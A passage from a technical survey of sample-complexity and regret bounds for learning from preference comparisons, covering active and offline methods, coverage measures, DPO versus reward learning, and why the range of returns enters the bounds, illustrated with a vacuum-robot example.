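5. Ask the judge to compare the two trajectories in every pair.
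6. Fit θ̂ to her answers by maximum likelihood.
7. Return the policy with the highest value under θ̂ and the model.

The table shows the third step for the robot with three policies and λ = 1. Each row gives the uncertainty of each pair before a choice, and the learner takes the pair with the largest uncertainty.

| Choice | Careful and parked, difference (1, 0) | Fast and parked, difference (3, 3) | Fast and careful, difference (2, 3) | Chosen pair |
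|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 4.24 | 3.61 | Fast and parked |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.08 | Fast and careful |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 | Fast and parked |
| Fourth | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Fast and careful |
| Fifth | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Careful and parked |

The first choice favours long feature differences because they change the owner's preference probability most for a given change in the weights. Comparing the chosen pair also lowers the uncertainty of the other two, but least for the pair with difference (1, 0), whose direction differs most from that of the chosen pair. By the fifth choice, the (1, 0) pair is the most uncertain.

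Even if the owner could easily see that a parked robot is useless, REGIME keeps running the parked policy because she has not yet been asked any questions. Three of the five rounds above include that policy. The regret during learning can therefore be large, and the guarantee covers only the policy returned at the end. The advantage is that the same recordings can serve several owners with different weights, provided their rewards are linear in the same features. The owner can also answer all the questions in one sitting or split them among many people. With the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, she would have to wait for the robot between questions. Zhan and colleagues compare their procedure with that of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, where people labelled most of the comparisons independently of the later training.

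With H and the norm bounds left out, REGIME returns an ε-optimal policy after a number of comparisons of order

κ² d² / ε².

We can see where this comes from if we ignore errors in the model. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the returned one. Because π̂ is the best policy under θ̂, its value falls short of the optimum by at most ⟨φ(π\*) − φ(π̂), θ − θ̂⟩. As in the previous section, this is at most the uncertainty of the pair (π\*, π̂) times ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ. The second factor is of order κ√(Hd), since there are Hd unknown weights.

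Choosing the most uncertain pair each time bounds the first factor. The squared uncertainties of the N chosen pairs add up to at most about Hd, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Each chosen pair was the most uncertain at the time, and uncertainties never rise, so after N choices every pair of policies has an uncertainty of at most about √(Hd/N). This includes the pair (π\*, π̂), even though the learner does not yet know which policies these are. The shortfall is therefore at most about κHd/√N, which falls below ε once N reaches about κ²H²d²/ε².

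The number of states appears nowhere in this argument. A policy may pass through millions of states, but the judge's answers depend on it only through its Hd average features, and once these directions are covered, so is every policy. The robot still has to learn its way around, but it can do that unattended. For an unknown environment with finitely many states, Zhan and colleagues give these totals, again without H and the norm bounds:

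| | Trajectory pairs | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²) / ε² | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²) / ε² |
| REGIME | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²) / ε² | κ²d² / ε² |

With a thousand states, four actions, ten features, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, the term with |S| is 4 billion and the other is about 260,000. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, so these numbers are not predictions, but their ratio of about 15,000 indicates how much human effort the separation can save. The saving disappears with one-hot features, because d then equals |S||A|.

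The full theorem is less encouraging. It requires

N ≥ λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ) / ε², with λ ≥ 4HR²,

up to constants and further logarithms. With the smallest permitted λ, the number of comparisons grows like κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε². For H = 20, the factor H⁵ alone is 3.2 million. Two of the five powers reflect the Hd unknown weights, and the others come from the norm bounds and λ. The powers of B and R make sense only for a fixed scale of the features, such as R = 1. Dividing all features by ten and multiplying all weights by ten leaves the problem exactly as it was, but it would make B²R⁴ a hundred times smaller.

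The model must also be accurate to within ε′ = ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)), which requires more driving but no more answers.

In a linear MDP, the number of states may be infinite, and learning a model of all transition probabilities can be infeasible. Zhan and colleagues avoid the need for such a model. REGIME uses the model only to calculate average features, and each average feature is the value of a policy under an artificial reward equal to that feature at one step and zero at all others. The learner can therefore estimate the averages with standard policy evaluation methods. It first collects K exploratory trajectories by rewarding itself for entering poorly known parts of the feature space. K grows like d⁵ times the logarithm of the effective number of policies, and the number of comparisons is the same as before. For a suitable class of policies that logarithm is about Hd, so neither count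 depends on the number of states.

None of this removes the search over pairs of policies. REGIME performs it without a judge waiting, but it still has to perform it.

### Drawing a reward at random

Wu and Sun replace the search with random sampling. In each round, their algorithm fits θ̂ and draws a weight vector from a normal distribution centred on θ̂, with covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹. The draw stays close to θ̂ in directions that the comparisons have covered and varies widely in the others. The learner then plans as though the drawn weights were the true ones. Because these weights assign a reward to every step, the learner can again plan by dynamic programming.

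The lopsided data from the previous section show how this leads to exploration. Those data determine the sum of the two weights well, but each weight only to within about 0.5. Suppose the learner draws weights with this uncertainty around the true values. Fast driving then has a value near 1.5 in almost every draw, while the value of careful driving varies with the room weight. In about 18% of the draws, careful driving has the higher value, so the robot tries it. Better data would make such draws less common.

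Wu and Sun's algorithm works in linear MDPs with unknown transitions. It also adds noise to its estimates of future value, and caps those estimates where it has little data. The judge compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, whereas Christiano and colleagues drew both clips from the same policy. Wu and Sun argue that clips from the same policy become more alike as the policy settles, so comparing them gives the learner less information. Their proof also uses the fact that the older policy does not depend on the current round's noise, which lets them show that the learner is optimistic about its new policy with at least a constant probability.

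The learner does not have to ask about every pair. It considers two independent draws of the weights and calculates how far they disagree, on average, about the difference in return between the two trajectories. It asks the judge only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold η. The regret over T rounds is then of order

η T √d + d³ H^{5/2} √(κ + B²) √T + d^{17/2} H^{11/2} (κ + B²)^{3/2},

and the number of questions is at most of order d⁴(κ + B²)²/η². Here B bounds the length of θ, and the trajectory features have length at most 1.

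The threshold η lets the designer trade regret against the number of questions. With η = 1/√T, regret grows like √T and the bound on questions grows like T. Over a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, regret is 1,000 and the bound on questions is 1,000,000. With η = T^{−1/4}, regret is about 32,000 and the bound on questions is 1,000. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound for a simpler problem, which shows that no algorithm for that problem can improve on this tradeoff as T grows.

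This was the first algorithm for learning from comparisons with both worst-case regret of order √T and polynomial running time, even for finitely many states. The bound is very loose. For d = 10 and H = 20, its last term exceeds 10^15, which is more than a learner could lose in 10^13 rounds. The theorem therefore shows that a computationally efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret, but it is of little use for predicting how the algorithm would perform on a real task.

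Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the random draw and use any existing reinforcement learning algorithm for planning. They assume that this algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any weights. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for finite and linear MDPs, and in practice a deep learning method takes their place. Under this assumption, the regret is of order √(κd³T) in any environment. With d = 10, the factor that depends on d is 32, compared with 1,000 in Wu and Sun's bound.

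A variant centres the draws on zero instead of θ̂. It ignores what the judge seems to like and explores where the comparisons are least informative. This can cause a lot of regret during learning, but it yields an ε-optimal policy after about κd³/ε² comparisons. REGIME's bound is κ²d²/ε², so the new one is smaller when κ is larger than d. For ten features and return differences of up to 5, κ is about 150, and the two expressions are about 150,000/ε² and 2.3 million/ε². The better dependence on κ comes from a sharper error bound for maximum likelihood, not from the random draws. Random draws usually add a factor of d, as they do here.

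The figure κd³/ε² counts only comparisons. Every round also calls the reinforcement learning algorithm, which may need many trajectories, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be slow. Their second algorithm reduces the burden on the judge in two ways. First, it collects pairs without asking the judge about them until the determinant of Σ has grown by a fixed factor. The determinant measures how much the data would shrink the volume of plausible weights. If the factor is 2 and d = 10, a million rounds need at most about 170 batches under typical scaling, so the judge can answer thousands of questions at a time.

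Second, the algorithm asks about only some of the pairs in a batch. It repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most, and stops once the determinant is as large as it would have been with one question about each pair. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. REGIME applies a similar idea to policies, which are too numerous to search, but here the learner chooses from a finite list of recorded trajectories, which is easy to search. Selecting pairs this way increases the regret bound by only a constant factor. The theorem does not guarantee fewer questions, because in the worst case √T regret requires a number of questions proportional to T.

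Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated cart that balances a pole, using preferences that a program generated from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, all versions performed nearly as well as an agent trained on that reward, and the version with D-optimal design reached the highest performance with far fewer questions. The task is simple and the simulated preferences always follow the assumed model, so the experiment mainly confirms that the method can be run.

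### Turning answers back into rewards

The most direct approach, from Wang and colleagues, leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and places an interface between it and the judge. The interface first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ for all later comparisons. When the algorithm requests a reward for a new trajectory τ, the interface checks the reward functions that are still compatible with the judge's answers so far. If they nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀), it returns that difference. Otherwise, it asks the judge to compare τ with τ₀ many times, applies σ⁻¹ to the observed frequency with which τ is preferred, returns the result, and discards the reward functions that do not fit it.

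Suppose τ₀ is a run with no clean rooms and no bumps, and the owner's answers give a run with one clean room the label 1 and a run with one bump the label −0.5. The interface can then label a run with three clean rooms and two bumps as 3(1) + 2(−0.5) = 2 without asking her. If the return of τ₀ is not 0, all labels are off by the same harmless constant.

The algorithm needs exactly as many trajectories as it would with real rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in the rewards. If it tolerates an error of g in each return, linear rewards require on the order of κ²d²/g² comparisons, because about d trajectories differ enough from earlier ones to need the judge, and each must be compared about κ²d/g² times. When preferences are over complete trajectories, the reinforcement learning algorithm has to learn from one number per episode. Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood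 estimation, which tolerates errors of about ε/√d, so the total becomes κ²d³/ε². The running time depends on the chosen algorithm, and methods that are fast with a reward at each step may not work with one number per episode.

The judge's task is the weak point. With two features, κ = 5.1, g = 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 19,000 repetitions of one question, ignoring constant factors. The proof treats the answers as independent, but a real owner would remember her first answer. Wang and colleagues themselves raise this doubt about a related scheme in which the judge ranks many copies of the same two items.

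Using a fixed opponent τ₀ can also be inefficient. Suppose τ₀ has return 0 and the learner wants to know which of two trajectories, with returns 5 and 6, is better. The judge prefers both to τ₀ more than 99% of the time, so telling them apart by comparing each with τ₀ takes about 200 times as many answers as comparing them with each other. The worst-case bounds don't show this difference because they use the same κ for every comparison. In practice, the difference favours opponents of similar quality, such as the previous policy in Wu and Sun's method.

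### The bounds in one notation

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, presented a regret bound of order √T for general function classes. Their algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning, learns estimates of future return from comparisons of whole trajectories. The bound depends on a new version of the eluder dimension that accounts both for feedback arriving only at the end of an episode and for its being a comparison. For linear MDPs this dimension is of order dH, and the regret is of order

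d H √T · max(H^{3/2}, κ).

Mao and colleagues write 1/κ where this formula has κ, because they define κ as the reciprocal.

Because of the maximum, the judge's noise does not affect the rate until κ exceeds H^{3/2}. For H = 20, that happens when return differences reach about 4.5. Below that point, the bound is smaller than Wu and Sun's by a factor of at least d². Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from rewards. Their near-optimality claim excludes factors that depend on the horizon and the problem, and one of these, κ, can be very large.

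More recently, *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, combines further exploration with a fixed, possibly biased set of existing comparisons from a rater of limited competence. Like the method of Novoseller and colleagues, theirs draws rewards and transitions from a posterior distribution, but it aims for a good final policy. They bound that policy's expected shortfall, averaged over the prior.

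The table below omits logarithms and norm bounds. Comparison counts are the number needed for an ε-optimal policy. A regret bound of C√T converts to such a count because a policy picked at random from those the learner ran falls short of optimal by at most C/√T on average, which reaches ε after C²/ε² rounds. Powers of H are not strictly comparable between rows, because some algorithms assume trajectory features have length at most 1 and others let this length grow with H. All rows assume the BTL model or a similar known link function, except the first, which assumes preference probabilities linear in the return difference.

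| Algorithm | Setting and assumptions | Guarantee | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling Posterior Sampling, Novoseller and colleagues | Finitely many states, unknown transitions, known prior | Average regret tends to 0 | Two planning problems per round |
| Optimistic algorithm, Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear trajectory score, known transitions | Regret κd√T | Search over pairs of policies, intractable in general |
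| Same, with exploration bonuses | Linear trajectory score, finitely many states, unknown transitions | Regret κd√T + H²√(\|S\|\|A\|dT) + H^{3/2}\|S\|√(\|A\|dT) | Same search |
| REGIME, Zhan and colleagues | Linear reward, method for reward-free exploration | κ²d²H⁵/ε² comparisons | Same search, without a judge waiting |
| REGIME for linear MDPs | Linear reward and transitions | κ²d²H⁵/ε² comparisons, trajectories independent of \|S\| | Same search |
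| Reward interface, Wang and colleagues | Linear reward, learner that tolerates small reward errors | κ²d³/ε² comparisons | Depends on the chosen learner |
| Randomized value iteration, Wu and Sun | Linear MDP, finitely many actions | Regret d³H^{5/2}√(κT), plus a large constant | Polynomial |
| Random draws, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Linear reward, reinforcement learning algorithm that works for any weights | Regret √(κd³T), or κd³/ε² comparisons with draws centred on zero | One call to that algorithm per round |
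| Same, with batches and D-optimal design | Same | Regret √(κd³T), number of batches logarithmic in T | Same, plus a greedy choice of questions |
| Recursive preference Q-learning, Mao and colleagues | Linear MDP, as a special case | Regret dH√T · max(H^{3/2}, κ) | The bound concerns regret, not running time |

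## What must a fixed set of comparisons contain?

Often the recordings and the owner's answers already exist, and the learner cannot add to them. In this offline setting, it cannot check a doubtful estimate by trying something out.

Suppose the vacuum robot can stay parked, clean the hall or clean the kitchen, where it gets tangled in loose cables. The true returns are 0, 1 and −1. The learner is given that parking has return 0 and that every return lies between −2 and 2. Its dataset has 999 comparisons of the hall with parking and one comparison of the kitchen with parking.

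The owner has a 27% chance of picking the kitchen run in that single comparison. If she does, the likelihood rises with the kitchen's return, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is 2, the largest value allowed. The hall's estimate is close to 1, so the robot goes to the kitchen every evening and loses 2 each time. The average loss over the owner's possible answers is 0.54. Another million comparisons of the hall with parking would not reduce it.

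The fit is still good by the measure that the maximum-likelihood theorem bounds. Only one pair in 1,000 involves the kitchen, so an error of 3 in its return adds 9/1,000 to the square of ‖θ̂ − θ‖_D. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate makes the problem worse because it favours options whose returns the learner has overestimated. With ten rooms as bad as the kitchen, each compared once with parking, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins its comparison.

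Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist with any amount of data. They construct a problem with a single decision, four actions and a linear reward in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every number of comparisons n > 1. They link the result to overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues observed in 2022, where the true reward first rises and then falls as training pushes a learned reward higher.

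### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

Zhu and colleagues address this problem by distrusting options about which the data contain little information. Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has four steps.

1. Fit θ̂ to the answers by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set of all weight vectors within distance f of θ̂ in the norm ‖·‖_{D+λI}, where f is the earlier error bound for maximum likelihood, of order κ√(d/n). The true θ lies in this set with probability at least 1 − δ.
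3. For each policy π, find the lowest value that any weight vector in the set gives it, measured relative to a fixed reference vector v. This lowest value is ⟨φ(π) − v, θ̂⟩ − f · ‖φ(π) − v‖_{(D+λI)⁻¹}.
4. Return the policy for which this number is highest.

The third step subtracts f times the uncertainty of the policy relative to v. For the robot, we can use one feature for cleaning the hall and one for cleaning the kitchen, with parking as the reference. In the table, we set f = 0.5 and λ = 0 and assume that the kitchen won its comparison.

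| Option | Estimated return | Uncertainty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 31.6 | −13.8 |

The robot now cleans the hall. (The kitchen's pessimistic value falls below −2 because the formula ignores the known limits on returns. Applying them would not change the choice.)

The proof that this works is short. When the true θ is in the set, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value relative to v. The returned policy π̂ has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy π\*. That number falls short of the true value of π\* by at most 2f times the uncertainty of π\*. The loss is therefore at most

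2f · ‖φ(π\*) − v‖_{(D+λI)⁻¹}.

The uncertainty of π̂ no longer appears, so the data need to cover only the best policy and the reference. Without pessimism, they would also have to cover every policy that might look good by mistake. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π\*, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover.

This protection can lead to a worse choice. If the kitchen were really worth 1.5, a pessimistic robot with these data would still clean the hall and lose 0.5 every evening. An exploring learner would visit the kitchen because of the same uncertainty.

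We need the reference v because comparisons measure only differences in reward. In the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the uncertainty of both actions grows without bound as λ approaches 0 if v = 0, but is at most 1 if v = (1, 0). Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

They also show that no method can do much better in general. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², they construct features for which every method loses at least a constant times

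Λ √(d/n)

on some problem where the best policy has uncertainty at most Λ. The upper bound for pessimistic maximum likelihood has the same dependence on Λ, d and n. It also contains κ, which the lower bound does not, so the two match only when the range of returns is fixed.

### Three measures of coverage

The uncertainty ‖φ(π) − v‖_{D⁻¹} measures coverage in feature space.

Trajectory coverage instead compares probabilities of complete trajectories. If μ is the distribution of the recorded trajectories, it is the largest ratio

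C_tr = max over τ of P_π(τ) / μ(τ).

State-action coverage looks at each step separately. It is the largest ratio between the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and the probability of finding that state and action at step h of a recording:

C_sa = max over h, s, a of P_π(s_h = s, a_h = a) / μ(s_h = s, a_h = a).

For all three measures, smaller numbers mean better coverage. To compare them, consider the problem where the state is just the step number, there are two actions, and the reward at each step depends on whether the action is right. The policy π always takes the right action, while each recorded action is right with probability 1/2, independently of the other steps, so C_sa = 2. A recording contains the right action at all H steps with probability 1/2^H, so C_tr = 2^H.

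For feature coverage, let feature h be 1 if the action at step h is right, and let v be the average feature vector of the recordings, whose entries are all 1/2. The feature difference of a random pair has variance 1/2 at each step and is uncorrelated across steps, so D is half the identity matrix. The uncertainty is then √(2 · H · (1/2)²) = √(H/2).

| H | State-action coverage | Trajectory coverage | Uncertainty in feature space |
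|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4.5 |

Better data only slow the exponential growth of C_tr with H. If the recordings contain the right action 90% of the time, C_sa is 1.11 for every H, while C_tr is about 8 for H = 20 and about 38,000 for H = 100.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024; separate from the REGIME paper) defines a measure that depends on which rewards are considered possible. Each candidate reward has an error in the value difference between π and a reference distribution, and a typical error in the return differences of the compared pairs. The coefficient C_r is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all candidate rewards. For linear rewards, it amounts to the uncertainty in feature space. If any function of the trajectory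 could be the reward, C_r can be as large as √C_tr. In the table's example for H = 20, √C_tr is 1,024, compared with 3.2 for the linear reward.

Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every candidate reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum, then picks the policy with the best worst-case value relative to the reference. For known transitions, its loss relative to any policy π is at most ε after a number of comparisons of order

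C_r² κ² log N / ε²,

where N again counts the distinguishable candidate rewards. For linear rewards, log N is about d, which recovers the rate of Zhu and colleagues. If the reference is the distribution of one side of the recorded pairs, the coefficient for that distribution itself is zero, so with high probability the learned policy has at least the average return of those recordings. Unknown transitions add a second error term, which shrinks at the same rate if the data cover the states and actions of π. The worst-case search is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set of rewards with a penalty in practice.

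### When state-action coverage is enough

When the data include a reward for each step, offline learning usually requires only state-action coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough when the data are comparisons. For any C > 1 and H ≥ 2, and any learning method, there is a problem with per-step rewards and C_sa at most C in which the expected loss is at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), regardless of the number of comparisons.

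A small example shows how this failure can happen. The robot cleans a carpet and then a tiled floor, using a soft or a hard brush on each. One surface needs the soft brush and the other needs the hard one. The right brush earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. In half the recordings the robot uses the soft brush on both surfaces, and in the other half it uses the hard brush on both. Every recording therefore has return 1, and the owner prefers each one half the time, regardless of which surface needs which brush. A learner cannot tell from her answers whether to use hard then soft or soft then hard. One of these has return 2 and the other 0, so a learner that guesses or mixes them falls short of the best return by at least 1 on average in one of the two cases. Yet C_sa is only 2, because each brush appears on each surface in half the recordings. If the learner saw the reward at each step, it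 could tell which brush each surface needs.

Ren and Xie nevertheless prove a guarantee for preferences that uses only state-action coverage. Their result is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' lower bound because the two allow different data. Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy generated both trajectories of every pair independently. Zhan and colleagues draw the two trajectories from separate distributions, measure coverage on only one of them, and don't require either to come from a Markov policy. Their lower bound also puts no limit on the number of states, while Ren and Xie's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

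No single Markov policy could have produced the brush recordings. If the robot had chosen a brush at random for each surface, a quarter of its runs would have used the hard brush and then the soft one, and another quarter the soft brush and then the hard one. Comparing these two kinds of run would show which is better.

The same reasoning works in general. Let e(τ) be the error of a candidate reward in the return of τ, and let A_h(s, a) be how much taking action a in state s at step h changes the expected total error, compared with following the recording policy μ. If μ is Markov, the variance of e(τ) is at least the sum over steps of the average of A_h² under μ. Errors at different steps then cannot hide each other, as they did for the two brushes. The error in the value difference between π and μ is the sum over steps of the average of A_h under π. Moving from averages under π to averages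 under μ costs a factor of C_sa, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

error in the value difference ≤ √(H · C_sa / 2) × typical error on the compared pairs.

For H = 20 and C_sa = 2, the multiplier is 4.5, close to the exact value of 3.2 in the table. Together with the upper bound of Zhan and colleagues, this means that state-action coverage is sufficient when transitions are known and each pair consists of two independent runs of one Markov policy. This still holds if the second trajectory comes from another distribution, provided it is independent of the first. But if the two runs in every pair used the same brush on the carpet, the comparisons would contain no information about the carpet, even if every run came from a suitable policy.

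Datasets pooled from several policies, like the brush recordings, may therefore be less informative than their state-action coverage suggests. For text, state-action coverage is no easier to achieve than trajectory coverage, because the last state and action determine the whole trajectory, so C_sa is as large as C_tr.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that trajectory coverage matters in the worst case. Every method loses at least a constant times min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)) on some problem with C_tr at most C. A dataset with poor trajectory coverage can still be useful, though. In the table's example with H = 20, C_tr is over a million, but a learner that knows the reward is linear needs only a modest amount of data.

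The requirement changes again if the judge compares single actions instead of trajectories. Zhan and colleagues assume that she judges two actions in the same state by the best return obtainable after each. The data must then include the states that the best policy visits, its actions there, and enough of the alternative actions. If the best action always beats the others by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and the learner can take the action with the highest estimate. However, the judge has to know the best return obtainable after each action.

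### The price of one label per episode

Ren and Xie also measure how much a learner loses when it receives one label per episode instead of a reward at each step. Their algorithm, OPAC, starts with a policy that chooses actions at random, then repeats two steps. It first searches for a reward function and a value function that fit the labels and the observed transitions but rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. OPAC returns one of the policies produced along the way, chosen at random.

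For scalar trajectory feedback with per-step rewards between 0 and 1 and labels between 0 and H, OPAC finds an ε-optimal policy from about

H⁴ C_sa / ε²

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes that the candidate functions include the true reward and satisfy the completeness condition from the earlier result of Chen and colleagues. Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound: even with C_sa at most 2 and deterministic transitions, some problems require a number of trajectories of order H⁴/ε². For rewards at each step, they cite a lower bound of order H³/ε².

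| Feedback | Trajectories or comparisons that suffice | Proven to be necessary at constant coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | Not part of Ren and Xie's results | H³/ε² |
| Scalar trajectory feedback | H⁴ C_sa/ε² | H⁴/ε² |
| Preferences | H⁴ C_sa/ε², times constants of the preference model | No matching bound |

The hard problems have one state per step and two actions. A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from if the n recordings use both actions equally often. A label can be H with probability r(τ)/H and 0 otherwise, so its mean is r(τ) and its standard deviation is up to H/2. Comparing the average labels for the two actions at one step then gives their reward difference with a standard error of about H/√n. If the true differences are about that small, the learner picks the wrong action at a sizeable share of the H steps and loses about H/√n each time. The total loss is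 of order H²/√n, which falls below ε once n reaches about H⁴/ε².

If the learner saw a reward at each step, the standard error in this problem would be about 1/√n and the learner would need about H²/ε² trajectories. If the label were the sum of H independent noisy step rewards, its standard deviation would be about √H/2 and the same calculation would give H³/ε². Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing the step rewards into one label, but in this example part of the increase comes from how noisy the theorem allows that label to be.

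The matching lower bound is for scalar feedback, not preferences. For preferences, Ren and Xie prove only an upper bound, for a version of OPAC that replaces the squared error on labels with the logistic loss. This bound has the same leading dependence on H and C_sa, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model and the range of returns. The earlier argument that turns exact labels into a judge's answers doesn't extend the lower bound to preferences, because the labels here are noisy. The noise of a BTL judge also does not grow with H. If all reward differences in the hard problem are very small, each can be estimated from her answers with a standard error of about 2.8/√n, so about H²/ε² comparisons would be enough. Other problems, especially ones with large return differences, may be harder for preferences, so the correct power of H is still unknown.

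### Learning a policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a policy to the comparisons without first estimating a reward. It relies on a formula from the usual two-stage method. After fitting a reward r̂, developers of language models typically maximize

expected r̂ − α · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this training, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy chooses response y to prompt x with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/α). Solving for the reward gives

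r̂(x, y) = α log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when a judge compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the BTL likelihood with the logarithm and adjusts the policy directly.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for linear rewards with d_R features and loglinear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a linear function of d_P features. If optimization is exact and coverage is constant, the statistical error is of order √(d_R/n) for reward learning, up to logarithmic factors, and d_P/(αn) for DPO. The penalty keeps both methods close to π_ref, which adds a loss of up to α · KL(π_opt‖π_ref), where π_opt is the best policy without the penalty.

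For a fixed α, the statistical error of DPO shrinks faster than that of reward learning as n grows, but the loss from the penalty remains. Reward learning can avoid that loss by setting α to 0, whereas the statistical error of DPO would then become infinite. DPO does best with α of order √(d_P/n), and its total error is then of the same order. Which method has the smaller error then depends on the number of features. With d_R = 10, d_P = 1,000 and n = 100,000, √(d_R/n) is 0.01 for reward learning and √(d_P/n) is 0.1 for DPO, so DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same error.

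The theorem for DPO assumes that the policy features can express every reward that the reward features can. Unless some features are redundant, d_P is then at least d_R, so DPO cannot have the advantage of fewer features. If both methods use the same features and π_ref is loglinear in them, they fit the same likelihood and return the same policy, apart from differences in the bounds on the weights. Nika and colleagues infer from their bounds that, with equal dimensions, reward learning is better for small n and DPO for large n. That difference probably reflects how they measured and bounded the errors. If the fitted rewards are off by at most e, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for them has a true penalized objective at most e²/(2α) below the optimum. This gives reward learning a rate of d_R/(αn) as well.

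Nika and colleagues extend the comparison to decision processes with deterministic transitions. They expect the difference in dimensions to be larger there, because a reward with few features can require a complicated policy.

Neither method is pessimistic in the sense of Zhu and colleagues. The bounds of Nika and colleagues contain one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix, so they require data in every direction, not only those that matter for the best policy. Zhu and colleagues, however, see the penalty as a practical substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy near behaviour that the data cover. How well this works depends on α. Suppose π_ref chooses parking, the hall and the kitchen as often as they appear in the robot's dataset, and the kitchen has won its only comparison. With α = 1, the robot goes to the kitchen 0.2% of the time, but it also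 stays parked 27% of the time. With α = 0.1, it goes to the kitchen 96% of the time.

### Choosing which recorded pairs to label

Sometimes a learner has a fixed set of recordings but can still decide which pairs a person should compare. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose the pairs by how much several fitted models disagree about them. The algorithm fits a set of reward functions to random resamples of the answers so far, and trains a value function for each on the recordings. If V_i(τ) is the value that model i assigns to trajectory τ, the algorithm looks for the pair that maximizes

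|(V_i(τ1) − V_j(τ1)) − (V_i(τ2) − V_j(τ2))|.

Suppose two models both give the hall a value of 1, but one gives the kitchen 2 and the other gives it −2. Comparing the hall with the kitchen then scores 4. If the models had differed by the same amount on both rooms, the score would correctly be 0, because comparing the rooms could not distinguish the models. Yang and colleagues use values instead of rewards so that the person does not spend time on details of the reward that do not affect the best policy.

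After collecting the answers, OPRIDE reduces the weight of future rewards where the models' value estimates vary most, which is another form of pessimism. Yang and colleagues report strong results with as few as ten comparisons on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Their theoretical analysis covers a related procedure that keeps a set of policies that might still be best and requests a comparison of the two whose difference in value is most uncertain.

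In the dataset with the kitchen, such a learner could show the owner the only kitchen recording again, next to a parked run. About a hundred independent answers would make it clear that parking is better. With the brush recordings, no choice of questions would help, because both runs in every pair have the same return. The robot would first have to record a run with two different brushes.

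## Why does the range of returns enter the bounds exponentially, and can that be avoided?

Nearly every guarantee for learning from comparisons contains κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over the possible return differences x. If returns differ by at most 1, κ is 5.1 and has little effect on the guarantee. But κ grows exponentially with the range of returns, which makes many of these guarantees useless for long tasks.

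### How much a lopsided comparison reveals

Differentiating σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) gives the slope

σ′(x) = exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x))².

Inverting this fraction and expanding the square gives

1/σ′(x) = 2 + exp(x) + exp(−x).

The slope σ′(x) is the rate at which the preference probability changes with the return difference x. It is 0.25 at x = 0 and about 0.000045 at x = 10, roughly 5,500 times smaller. The variance of a single answer is also σ′(x). The information an answer carries about x is the squared slope divided by this variance, which is again σ′(x). After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is therefore about √(1/(nσ′(x))).

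| Return difference | Chance that the judge picks the better run | 1/σ′ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 485 million | 49 billion |

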